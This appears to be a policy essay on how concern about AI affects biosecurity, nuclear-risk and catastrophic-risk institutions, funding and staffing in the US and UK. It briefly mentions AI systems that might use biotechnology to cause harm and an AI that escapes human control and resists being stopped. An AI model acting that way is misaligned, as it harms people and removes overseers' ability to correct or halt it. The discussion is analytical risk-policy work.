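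On November 5, the White House finally issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

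Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that verification is a real improvement because the 2024 framework relied heavily on suppliers' own assurances, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the journal's report. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but thinks that some of its wording is vague and that a determined attacker could find ways around it. The rules don't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, though some suppliers may screen every customer anyway because it is simpler.

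The policy assigns much of the work to NIST but provides no corresponding funding. NIST has to write standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers' defences while both the White House and the House want to cut its laboratory budget. If it has to borrow staff from other programmes, the policy could crowd out some of their work, much as the smallpox campaign did in county health departments.

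The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine bipartisan House and Senate bills into one law that covers every DNA supplier, and to pass it early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Sentinel Bio, a private biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists these targets, along with keeping DNA cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

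Concern about AI was probably a large part of why federal policy included screening in 2023 and why Congress came under pressure over it in 2026. It had less to do with the November policy, which the White House issued under the May 2025 order on laboratory research. Without concern about AI, the argument about COVID-19's origins might still have led to some kind of screening rule, though probably later and with fewer powerful supporters.

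### The White House biosecurity team

While the screening policy was stalled, the White House had few people to work on it. Up to 30 people there had worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term, three former officials told the Post in the article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. These staff coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological dangers and gave scientific advice to senior officials.

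The team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration relied on a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-time employee from RAND. It also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and removed all the staff of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a permanent office that Congress created in 2022. The staffing details come from anonymous former officials, who may have exaggerated the importance of their old team, but a White House official who replied to the Post didn't address its questions about staffing.

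There is no sign that AI safety work displaced these jobs. They were lost during broad cuts and reorganisations, while the administration was trying to remove obstacles to AI development. But the cuts are also evidence against a strong version of the claim that AI is a complement to biosecurity. OpenAI briefed the administration on biological risks in the summer of 2025 and invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting in July, the month the AI Action Plan was released. A year later, the White House still hadn't rebuilt the team.

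Two separate developments changed the situation in the spring of 2026. One was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after which the pandemic office reopened, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The other was a new generation of AI models that could break into computer networks. Officials who had opposed government oversight of unreleased models began to support it, and their concern seems to have spread from hacking to biology. By August, OpenAI had given the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risk. Politico reported that month that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

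The alarms over Ebola and AI came in the same season, so we can't separate their effects by timing, but the kinds of action that followed can help. The pandemic office exists to coordinate the response to outbreaks, so Ebola is enough to explain why it reopened, and neither newspaper attributes the reopening to AI. An initiative that involves the cybersecurity office is hard to explain without AI. At least one part of the revival was therefore probably due to a natural outbreak rather than to AI.

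The part of the revival that AI can explain has so far consisted mostly of meetings and policy work. These can matter a great deal, but they don't replace experienced staff. One former White House expert told the Post that the administration had damaged its own ability to make lasting policies. Funding hadn't increased by August either. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts.

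### Biodefence plans from OpenAI and Harvard

OpenAI has also begun to present itself as a supplier of biodefence. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) defines biological threats as natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse. OpenAI offers governments, laboratories and nonprofits access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and promises help with medicines, early warning, diagnosis and preparedness. The plan also covers respirators, cleaner air and other ways to slow an infection without drugs.

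OpenAI's plan suggests that concern about AI can lead to work on more than AI models. OpenAI states that many biological dangers have causes unrelated to AI, such as globalisation and ecological change. But the plan contains no budget and mostly offers access to OpenAI's own products. A health agency with too few epidemiologists may get more done if a model helps them interpret data, but it still has to pay them. OpenAI also benefits if governments come to rely on its models, so its interest in biodefence is partly commercial.

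The company's grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative has a narrower aim, which is to share information about biological risks from AI. The Pentagon is using AI to study billions of small changes to antibodies, partly to prepare for new coronavirus variants. That work could help in a natural pandemic even if nobody uses AI to make a bioweapon.

A more independent set of proposals came from Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, from a project led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who had been Biden's homeland security adviser. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that the convergence of AI and biology is giving more people access to dangerous capabilities. It proposes that the United States discourage attacks partly by becoming good at withstanding them. An attacker has less to gain if health agencies can find an outbreak early and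 contain it.

Their proposals are much broader than AI. The main chapters cover prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. Prevention includes safeguards for chatbots and biological design tools, rules for biological data, DNA screening and laboratory regulation. The detection chapter uses COVID-19 to show where existing monitoring fails, and discusses how the country could build, pay for and govern a better system. Nearly two-thirds of the pages in these chapters deal with detection, response and resilience, which would help regardless of what caused the outbreak. However, page counts are a crude measure of priorities, and a government could adopt the AI rules while ignoring the more expensive chapters.

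### Does concern about AI narrow biosecurity?

Critics worry that governments and donors will do that. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools. 王 reports that she wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Her argument concerns both the limits of screening, which leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen, and how to divide money within biosecurity.

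The objection has force because defences differ in the outbreaks they help against. The table gives a rough classification.

| Defence | Natural outbreak | Laboratory accident | Small group of attackers | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | No | No | Yes | Little |
| DNA screening | No | Little | Yes | Little |
| Limits on risky research | Little | Yes | Little | Little |
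| Arms control and intelligence | No | Little | Some | Yes |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccines, hospitals, masks and clean air | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Money spent because of concern about AI will do almost nothing about a virus that passes from animals to people if it goes mainly to the items in the first two rows. Spending it on the last two will also benefit people who never think about AI.

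A good test case is Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, which sought projects to prevent engineered biological threats or improve the response if prevention failed. It gave three main reasons for concern: AI could help people make new weapons, AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to cause harm, and well-intentioned scientists might create something catastrophic, such as mirror bacteria. Because these problems seemed increasingly urgent, the team wanted to "spend more and spend faster", and expected to make more than $100 million in grants that year.

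This is unusually direct evidence that AI can lead a funder to increase its biosecurity budget. Coefficient Giving stated its reason before making most of the year's grants, and its later totals matched the plan. However, mirror bacteria might have justified part of the increase on their own, since they would be dangerous even without AI.

The call also fits the narrowing objection, since it covers engineered threats and doesn't aim to prevent natural ones. But AI didn't create that preference, as Coefficient Giving had concentrated on the worst possible pandemics for years before ChatGPT. It thought that other funders neglected them and that engineered pathogens could kill far more people than natural ones. Large health foundations already fund research on natural disease on a much bigger scale, so a specialist funder can reasonably focus elsewhere in the field.

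A narrower focus can also leave more money for general defences than before. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million in 2024 to over $150 million by September 2026. If all of the $30 million but only a third of the $150 million went to defences against any outbreak, the share for these general defences would have fallen from 100 to 33 percent, while the amount rose from $30 million to $50 million. That would be share displacement within biosecurity, but not crowding out unless general defences would otherwise have received even more. Classifying the actual grants by the rows of the table would show whether anything like this has happened.

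Critics can reply that researchers choose topics that attract funding. Someone who studies influenza in poultry might rewrite a proposal around engineered viruses to win a grant, as some microbiologists seem to have turned to anthrax after 2001. Natural diseases would then get less study, even if no foundation's accounts showed a cut. The second half of Coefficient Giving's call limits this danger because better detection or protective equipment can help against both natural and engineered outbreaks, unlike research on how to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions.

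Government decisions give the narrowing objection more support. The House bill for 2027 would add money for emergency medicines but take more than twice as much from hospital preparedness, which Gronvall wants to protect. Nothing suggests that legislators made this choice because of AI. Still, the general defences that AI concern might strengthen are losing money for other reasons, while officials spend more of their time on AI and DNA screening. Gronvall has had chances to make her case, and testified in September 2026 at the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's hearing *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*.

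Laboratory accidents, at least, remain on the agenda. In the summer of 2026 the White House issued a separate policy on risky pathogen research, which bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including work on mirror life and the revival of extinct pathogens. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even scientists who favour tighter rules had mixed views of it. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch says the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, and Gronvall accuses the government of trying to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

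If this policy harms research on natural disease, the main cause will be the dispute over COVID-19's origins, which began years before most officials worried about AI. Any measure of a shift away from natural disease after 2023 should therefore count these projects separately.

Government weapons programmes fit least well into the AI agenda. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, written partly in response to the Post's report, starts with active offensive programmes in Russia and North Korea, then covers small-scale crimes, natural disease and laboratory accidents before AI. The article that CGSR summarises likewise describes a few "persistent problem actors" and recommends better intelligence and defences. AI could help these states too, but they already employ trained scientists and can make their own DNA, so American rules for chatbots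 and DNA suppliers would hardly slow them down. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors to check whether they comply.

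## Institutions, expertise and staff that several risks share

Natural outbreaks, misused chatbots and nuclear war need different defences, but one government office can plan for all three, and one scientist may work on two of them. Sharing offices and staff could make each field's money go further, but it could also give a few specialists more work without any extra help.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

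The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2022, as part of the yearly defence bill, is meant to make the US government consider catastrophic risks together. Former national security officials writing in Breaking Defense (2022) had urged Congress to pass it, arguing that COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had exposed dangers the government might be underestimating. The chatbot boom can't explain the law, because two senators introduced the original bill in June, months before ChatGPT came out. The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies", but not AI by name.

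The U.S. Senate's original bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, would have created an interagency committee. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee would have judged whether the government's plans for continuing to function were adequate for each danger. Congress left the committee out of the final law, which is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Instead, the law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate with senior officials from sixteen offices and departments, including the aid agency USAID, which has since closed. It gives the secretary no new authority except to organise the required assessments and reports.

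| What the Act requires | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of catastrophic risks | December 2023 | Published about ten months late |
| Further assessments | Every ten years | Next one due in 2033 |
| A strategy for protecting civilians, added to federal response plans | None | No clear public sign of completion |
| A national exercise to test the strategy | Within a year of adding it | No clear public sign of completion |

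The date of the assessment comes from Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, who wrote in mid-November that it had appeared two weeks earlier.

The civilian strategy could help against more dangers than any other part of the Act. Planners must assume that a catastrophe has knocked out power, water, transport and hospitals, that state and local governments can hardly function, and that the army is busy elsewhere. A plan for feeding people in those conditions would be useful after a nuclear attack, a severe pandemic or a cyberattack by an AI system. But the deadline for the exercise depends on when officials finish the strategy, so an administration can put off both indefinitely.

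The Act also had few people to defend it. Rob Portman, the Republican senator who introduced the bill, retired eleven days after it became law. Gary Peters, his Democratic co-sponsor, leaves the Senate in January 2027.

### RAND's assessment

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned from RAND, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concludes that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of human activity. Willis and colleagues expected the risks from asteroids and volcanoes to stay level or fall, but could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

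Congress would struggle to use this assessment to divide a budget among risks. The Act called for expert estimates of the likelihood of catastrophes over the next 30 years, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. Their caution is understandable, since estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80 percent, and there is little evidence of any kind about the risk from AI. But to equalise marginal returns, a planner needs at least a rough idea of how much another million dollars would reduce each risk.

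Willis and colleagues don't rank the dangers in their five main recommendations either. They want governments to assess catastrophic risks thoroughly, fund more research on them, make plans where the evidence is good enough, talk more with other countries, and keep plans flexible where uncertainty will remain. The research recommendation has had little visible effect on budgets, since total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027.

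Even this joint assessment relied on separate specialists. Twelve of its 19 authors each worked on a single risk, and the other seven worked on themes common to all the risks. Governments can therefore share editing, a method and meetings across risks, but they still need specialists in each one, such as volcanologists.

In RAND's list of possible countermeasures, the measures for preventing each catastrophe have almost nothing in common. They include deflecting an asteroid, reducing the number of nuclear weapons and vaccinating people against likely diseases. The overlap comes after disaster strikes, when evacuation, stockpiles, public warnings and plans for keeping government running help with several dangers. This overlap hardly helps with AI. Willis and colleagues listed response and recovery as not applicable to AI because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take.

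That objection seems too pessimistic for some AI disasters. If an AI system shut down a power grid, emergency managers would need generators and fuel, just as they do after a hurricane. But the objection is much stronger for an AI system that escapes human control, because disaster agencies have no plan for a system that resists attempts to stop it.

### FEMA as a shared institution

FEMA is the main American example of an *all-hazards capability*, one that helps against many kinds of disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) traces this role to 1979, the agency's first year, when President Carter gave it responsibility for both civil defence and ordinary emergencies. In 1980, he used the agency to set up a processing centre for Cuban refugees. In 2023, FEMA assisted with 84 emergencies and major disasters declared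 by the president. It also deployed eleven times in 2022 and 2023 to incidents outside the main disaster law.

Officials keep turning to FEMA because it knows how to coordinate federal agencies, states and charities, whatever the cause of the emergency. That also makes it a natural choice to plan for AI disasters. But FEMA has limited staff, and the Congressional Research Service warns that heavier demands on them could reduce the agency's capacity. Unless Congress also pays for more staff, each new job leaves FEMA a little less able to do its others.

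FEMA's future is uncertain for reasons unrelated to AI. President Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its present form, and a council he appointed proposed large changes in May 2026. Gardner (2026) reports in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* that in September FEMA's administrator redefined the term to mean "strategic coordination" of the emergency services, with the aim of keeping people and property safe and essential work running. The definition keeps coordination, the part of FEMA's work most useful against unfamiliar catastrophes. However, it doesn't mention recovering from disasters or preparing for them, and preparation is most of a strategy for a national catastrophe.

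### Britain's risk register

Britain compares dangers more directly than the United States does. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a secret assessment, lists nearly 90 risks, from pandemics to terrorist attacks and power cuts. Officials imagine a reasonable worst case for each one and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A pandemic scores 5 for impact.

AI doesn't fit this system well. The 2023 register listed it as a *chronic risk*, a long-term problem that can make emergencies more likely or more severe, and didn't score it alongside other risks. This is reasonable because AI could contribute to many kinds of disaster. But a minister who uses the chart to identify the gravest risks will find pandemics and not AI, even though the news gives the opposite impression.

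The register also doesn't determine spending. Each risk has a lead department, so the health department handles pandemics and keeps most of the expertise on them. The Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, coordinates the response to major emergencies. The advantage of a central unit like this is that its generalist staff can move quickly from one danger to another, but its main weakness is that they know less about each one than specialists do.

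In 2021, the UK's National Audit Office reported that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Departments paused or postponed some of their pandemic planning. This is very good evidence that preparing for one risk can crowd out preparing for another, because the staff came from one team and the auditors could see what work they stopped doing.

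The no-deal planning had benefits too. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of it, told the official COVID-19 inquiry that the work had left the civil service better prepared for a crisis. His role gave him an obvious reason to think so, but officials who had spent months planning for medicine shortages plausibly found the experience useful in 2020. A year spent preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks could similarly make the unit better at handling a crisis while its pandemic plans went out of date.

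### Weapons experts in AI testing

AI oversight relies heavily on older fields for its knowledge of weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists in chemistry and biology and works with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and both tests covered biology. When the American body became CAISI in June 2025, the Trump administration told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

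The connection with weapons thus helped AI testing survive under a new government hostile to much of the previous AI agenda. AI policy has gained both expertise and political support from biosecurity, although the earlier history of DNA screening shows that biosecurity can also gain political support from AI.

Testing AI models for nuclear risks depends even more on existing specialists. American law keeps much of weapon design secret, so an AI company's staff usually can't know whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate, and writing a realistic test could reveal secrets. Since 2024, the NNSA, which runs the American warhead programme, has tested Anthropic's models for these risks. The agency and the company also developed a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. In early tests on invented questions, it caught about 95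 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

A few nuclear experts can help many people this way, because one classifier can check millions of conversations and Anthropic offered its approach to other companies. But the experts can't pass the work to newly hired programmers, who would need both security clearance and years of training.

### Severe harm in AI laws

Several AI rules also define severe harm partly through chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

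| Rule | How severe the harm must be | Role of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Expert-level help in making or releasing a weapon |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Creating or using a weapon |
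| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | No fixed number of deaths | Weapons are one of four risks that developers must always assess |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. All three rules also cover AI systems that cause harm without a human directing them.

These thresholds are far below a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. A chemical attack on a railway station could kill fifty people. The rules therefore create more demand for experts on terrorism and toxic chemicals than for people who plan vaccine production or negotiate limits on missiles. They cover nuclear weapons mainly where AI could help somebody build one, and do nothing about the thousands that governments already have.

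California's SB 53 requires AI companies to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. This could help if an AI incident turns into a physical emergency, because the staff who receive the report already have contacts in fire departments and hospitals. However, few of these staff have studied AI.

### Money or just time?

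Some of this work brings money to the older fields. AI institutes pay the biologists they hire, and companies pay for outside tests, such as SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5. In 2025, the EU's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with a separate contract for weapons risks. The White House also wants a larger budget for the NNSA programme that assesses AI's nuclear dangers, among other threats.

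But the money for AI testing mostly pays for finding out whether AI would help an attacker. It doesn't pay for vaccines, hospitals or inspections of nuclear plants. Staff at a defence laboratory may also have to fit AI tests around their other duties, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to pay the government specialists they consult. AI testing is therefore more likely to complement the study of threats than to complement other work on biosecurity or reducing nuclear risk.

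Suppose a laboratory has ten biological weapons experts and AI testing takes up a fifth of their time. If an AI institute pays for two more experts of the same quality, the laboratory can do as much of its old work as before. If the institute sends the money but the laboratory can't find anyone suitable to hire, the old work shrinks by a fifth even though the laboratory's funding has increased.

### What transfers and what doesn't

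How much one field gains from another's institutions depends on what those institutions can do. The table gives a rough classification.

| Capability | Pandemic | Nuclear attack | AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency coordination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup power, food and communications | Some | Yes | Yes, after a cyberattack |
| Hospital capacity | Yes | Yes | Only if people are hurt |
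| Tests of AI models | Some | Little | Yes |
| Vaccines | Yes | No | Only against an outbreak |
| Warhead verification | No | Yes, by supporting treaties | No |

The capabilities at the top concern people and organisations, while the last two depend on the physics or biology of a single danger. A smallpox vaccine doesn't protect against radiation, and equipment that confirms whether an object is a warhead can't show what a data centre is computing. Some of the know-how behind the equipment may still transfer. Negotiators who have worked out how to let inspectors visit a weapons site without learning its secrets could help design inspections of data centres.

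Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, make the general case for investing in the top of the table. They compare society to a tightrope walker whose balancing pole helps against anything that could knock the walker off, including things nobody predicted. The pole stands for *collective intelligence*, a group's ability to combine what its members know and act on it.

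In experiments where small groups worked on many kinds of task, from brainstorming to moral reasoning, a single factor explained 43 percent of the differences in performance. This suggests that some groups are generally better than others. How members interacted seemed to matter more than how clever each member was. Methods such as combining many people's estimates and putting the best forecasters into teams have beaten individual experts on short- and medium-term questions. A prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, also forecast disease rates more accurately than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

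These results justify spending some money on better forecasting and decision-making. They are weaker evidence that such spending would prevent a catastrophe. Ministers in a nuclear crisis may disagree about goals, hide information or distrust one another, and a small group solving puzzles in a laboratory faces few such problems. Forecasters also learn from feedback, which nobody gets on forecasts of extinction.

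### The objection to broad institutions

Broad institutions may have too little specialist knowledge. Coefficient Giving's chief executive notes, for example, that AI experts have recently predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. A resilience unit staffed by generalists could similarly misjudge a new pathogen or missile. The usual remedy is to have generalists coordinate specialists, as RAND did, but then the unit saves much less money than its supporters might hope.

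A broad label can also hide how narrow an institution's work has become. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) summarises more than 25 conversations about catastrophic risk that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had with people in and around *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. One reader complained that nearly all of the post was about AI. Another argued that events should advertise AI, biological and nuclear risks separately instead of promising all of them and discussing mainly one. That would be fairer to a nuclear analyst who might otherwise travel to a conference on catastrophic risk and find only one session on nuclear weapons.

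The other problem is the lack of a constituency. Breast cancer research has patients and doctors to campaign for it, and FEMA has governors who want help after floods. Almost nobody loses a job or a service if the government neglects a plan for several simultaneous catastrophes. As one would expect with so little organized support, the American Act lost its committee before it passed and most of its momentum afterwards.

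AI could help solve this problem by making more people care about catastrophes in general. But people frightened by AI may prefer to fund AI work, and AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for testing their own models but not for emergency food supplies. It may be more realistic to add capabilities that help with several risks to a popular programme. For example, a city could fund better backup communications through its hurricane budget, without asking voters to think about human extinction.

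### Competition for experienced staff

Staff are harder to share than a command centre, because the hours someone spends testing a chatbot can't also go to planning for a pandemic. Todd's organisation, 80,000 Hours, announced in 2025 that it would put most of its new effort into helping people make the arrival of very capable AI go well, while keeping its older advice on other problems online. It had previously encouraged many graduates to consider biosecurity and nuclear policy, so some who would have entered those fields will probably now choose AI.

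The size of that effect is unknown. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was still directing people interested in AI safety or biosecurity to the 80,000 Hours job board, so 80,000 Hours had not stopped helping biosecurity groups recruit. Many of its readers would have chosen AI anyway.

Todd found that the number of people working on AI safety had grown because newcomers had arrived and existing organisations had moved staff to it. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes, had started an AI policy think tank. Todd's impression was that at least 60 percent of the movement's resources for catastrophic risk now went to AI or related problems, and that even specialists in biological risk were concentrating on the overlap between AI and biology. He presented these as impressions from conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers he couldn't name, so they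 are more useful for forming hypotheses than for measuring how many people moved. As with money, a larger share for AI needn't mean fewer people working on other risks if the total has grown.

Much of the growth in technical AI safety has probably come from outside the older fields. The training programme MATS began as an idea for preparing software engineers to work on AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving, its first group had five fellows, and it now runs several groups a year of around 100 people. It accepts between 4 and 7 percent of applicants, so a group of 100 implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants, few of whom would otherwise have gone into arms inspection.

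Senior people are in shorter supply. Todd thought mentoring and management had again become the main limit on AI safety, because so many junior people had arrived. A good manager can move between fields much more easily than a virologist or a programmer. Biosecurity and nuclear groups are therefore more likely to lose a director or head of policy than a laboratory scientist to AI safety, and a small organisation may take years to recover from losing its director.

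Pay makes this worse. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at large AI companies. The Arms Control Association's annual budget was $1.6 million when MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field. Coefficient Giving doesn't intend to match the companies, but it is considering more competitive pay for its own staff, expects to help other AI safety groups do the same, and encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries. If AI nonprofits pay much more than nuclear ones, a policy analyst who would accept a small pay cut to work on arms control may not accept a large one.

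AI organisations also compete with one another for staff. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025. Its chief executive was sad to lose them but pleased that other groups could now employ people to do similar work. If most hiring is between AI organisations, high salaries at AI companies mainly hurt AI safety charities, and harm the older fields less than one would expect from the sums involved.

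### When a funder runs out of time

A foundation with plenty of money can still make fewer grants to other fields if it is short of staff. At Coefficient Giving, staff time is the main constraint. When a reader asked Todd why the foundation didn't double the small amount of money going to nuclear security, he replied that AI and biological risks were probably still more pressing, and that small grants in an unfamiliar field take up time that staff could use for larger grants elsewhere.

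An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a funder can always find projects that do 10 units of good per dollar. A $10 million AI grant that does 12 units per dollar achieves 20 million units more than spending the same money on those projects. A $500,000 nuclear grant that does 30 units per dollar does far more good per dollar, but its advantage over those projects is only 10 million units. If each grant takes a month to investigate and the funder has only one month, it should choose the AI grant. The nuclear grant would have to do 50 units per dollar to be equally attractive.

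In this example, AI crowds out nuclear work without taking any of its money, so more staff would help but a larger fortune wouldn't. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, and it has sped up its decisions by asking fewer people to approve each grant. It recently took only twelve days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety. Funders can also give a lump sum to a specialist group that chooses small grants itself, as donors to Longview's nuclear fund do.

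Reliable data on how specialists move between these fields would be easy to collect. Researchers could find out where everyone who held a biosecurity or nuclear policy fellowship between 2015 and 2021 works now. They would need to compare the departures with those of earlier fellows over the same number of years, because people often leave badly paid policy jobs in their thirties. They should also ask why each person left. In April 2025, the US health department began laying off about 10,000 people. An epidemiologist who lost her job there and now tests AI models would appear in the data as a loss to AI, although without the AI job she might have left biosecurity altogether.
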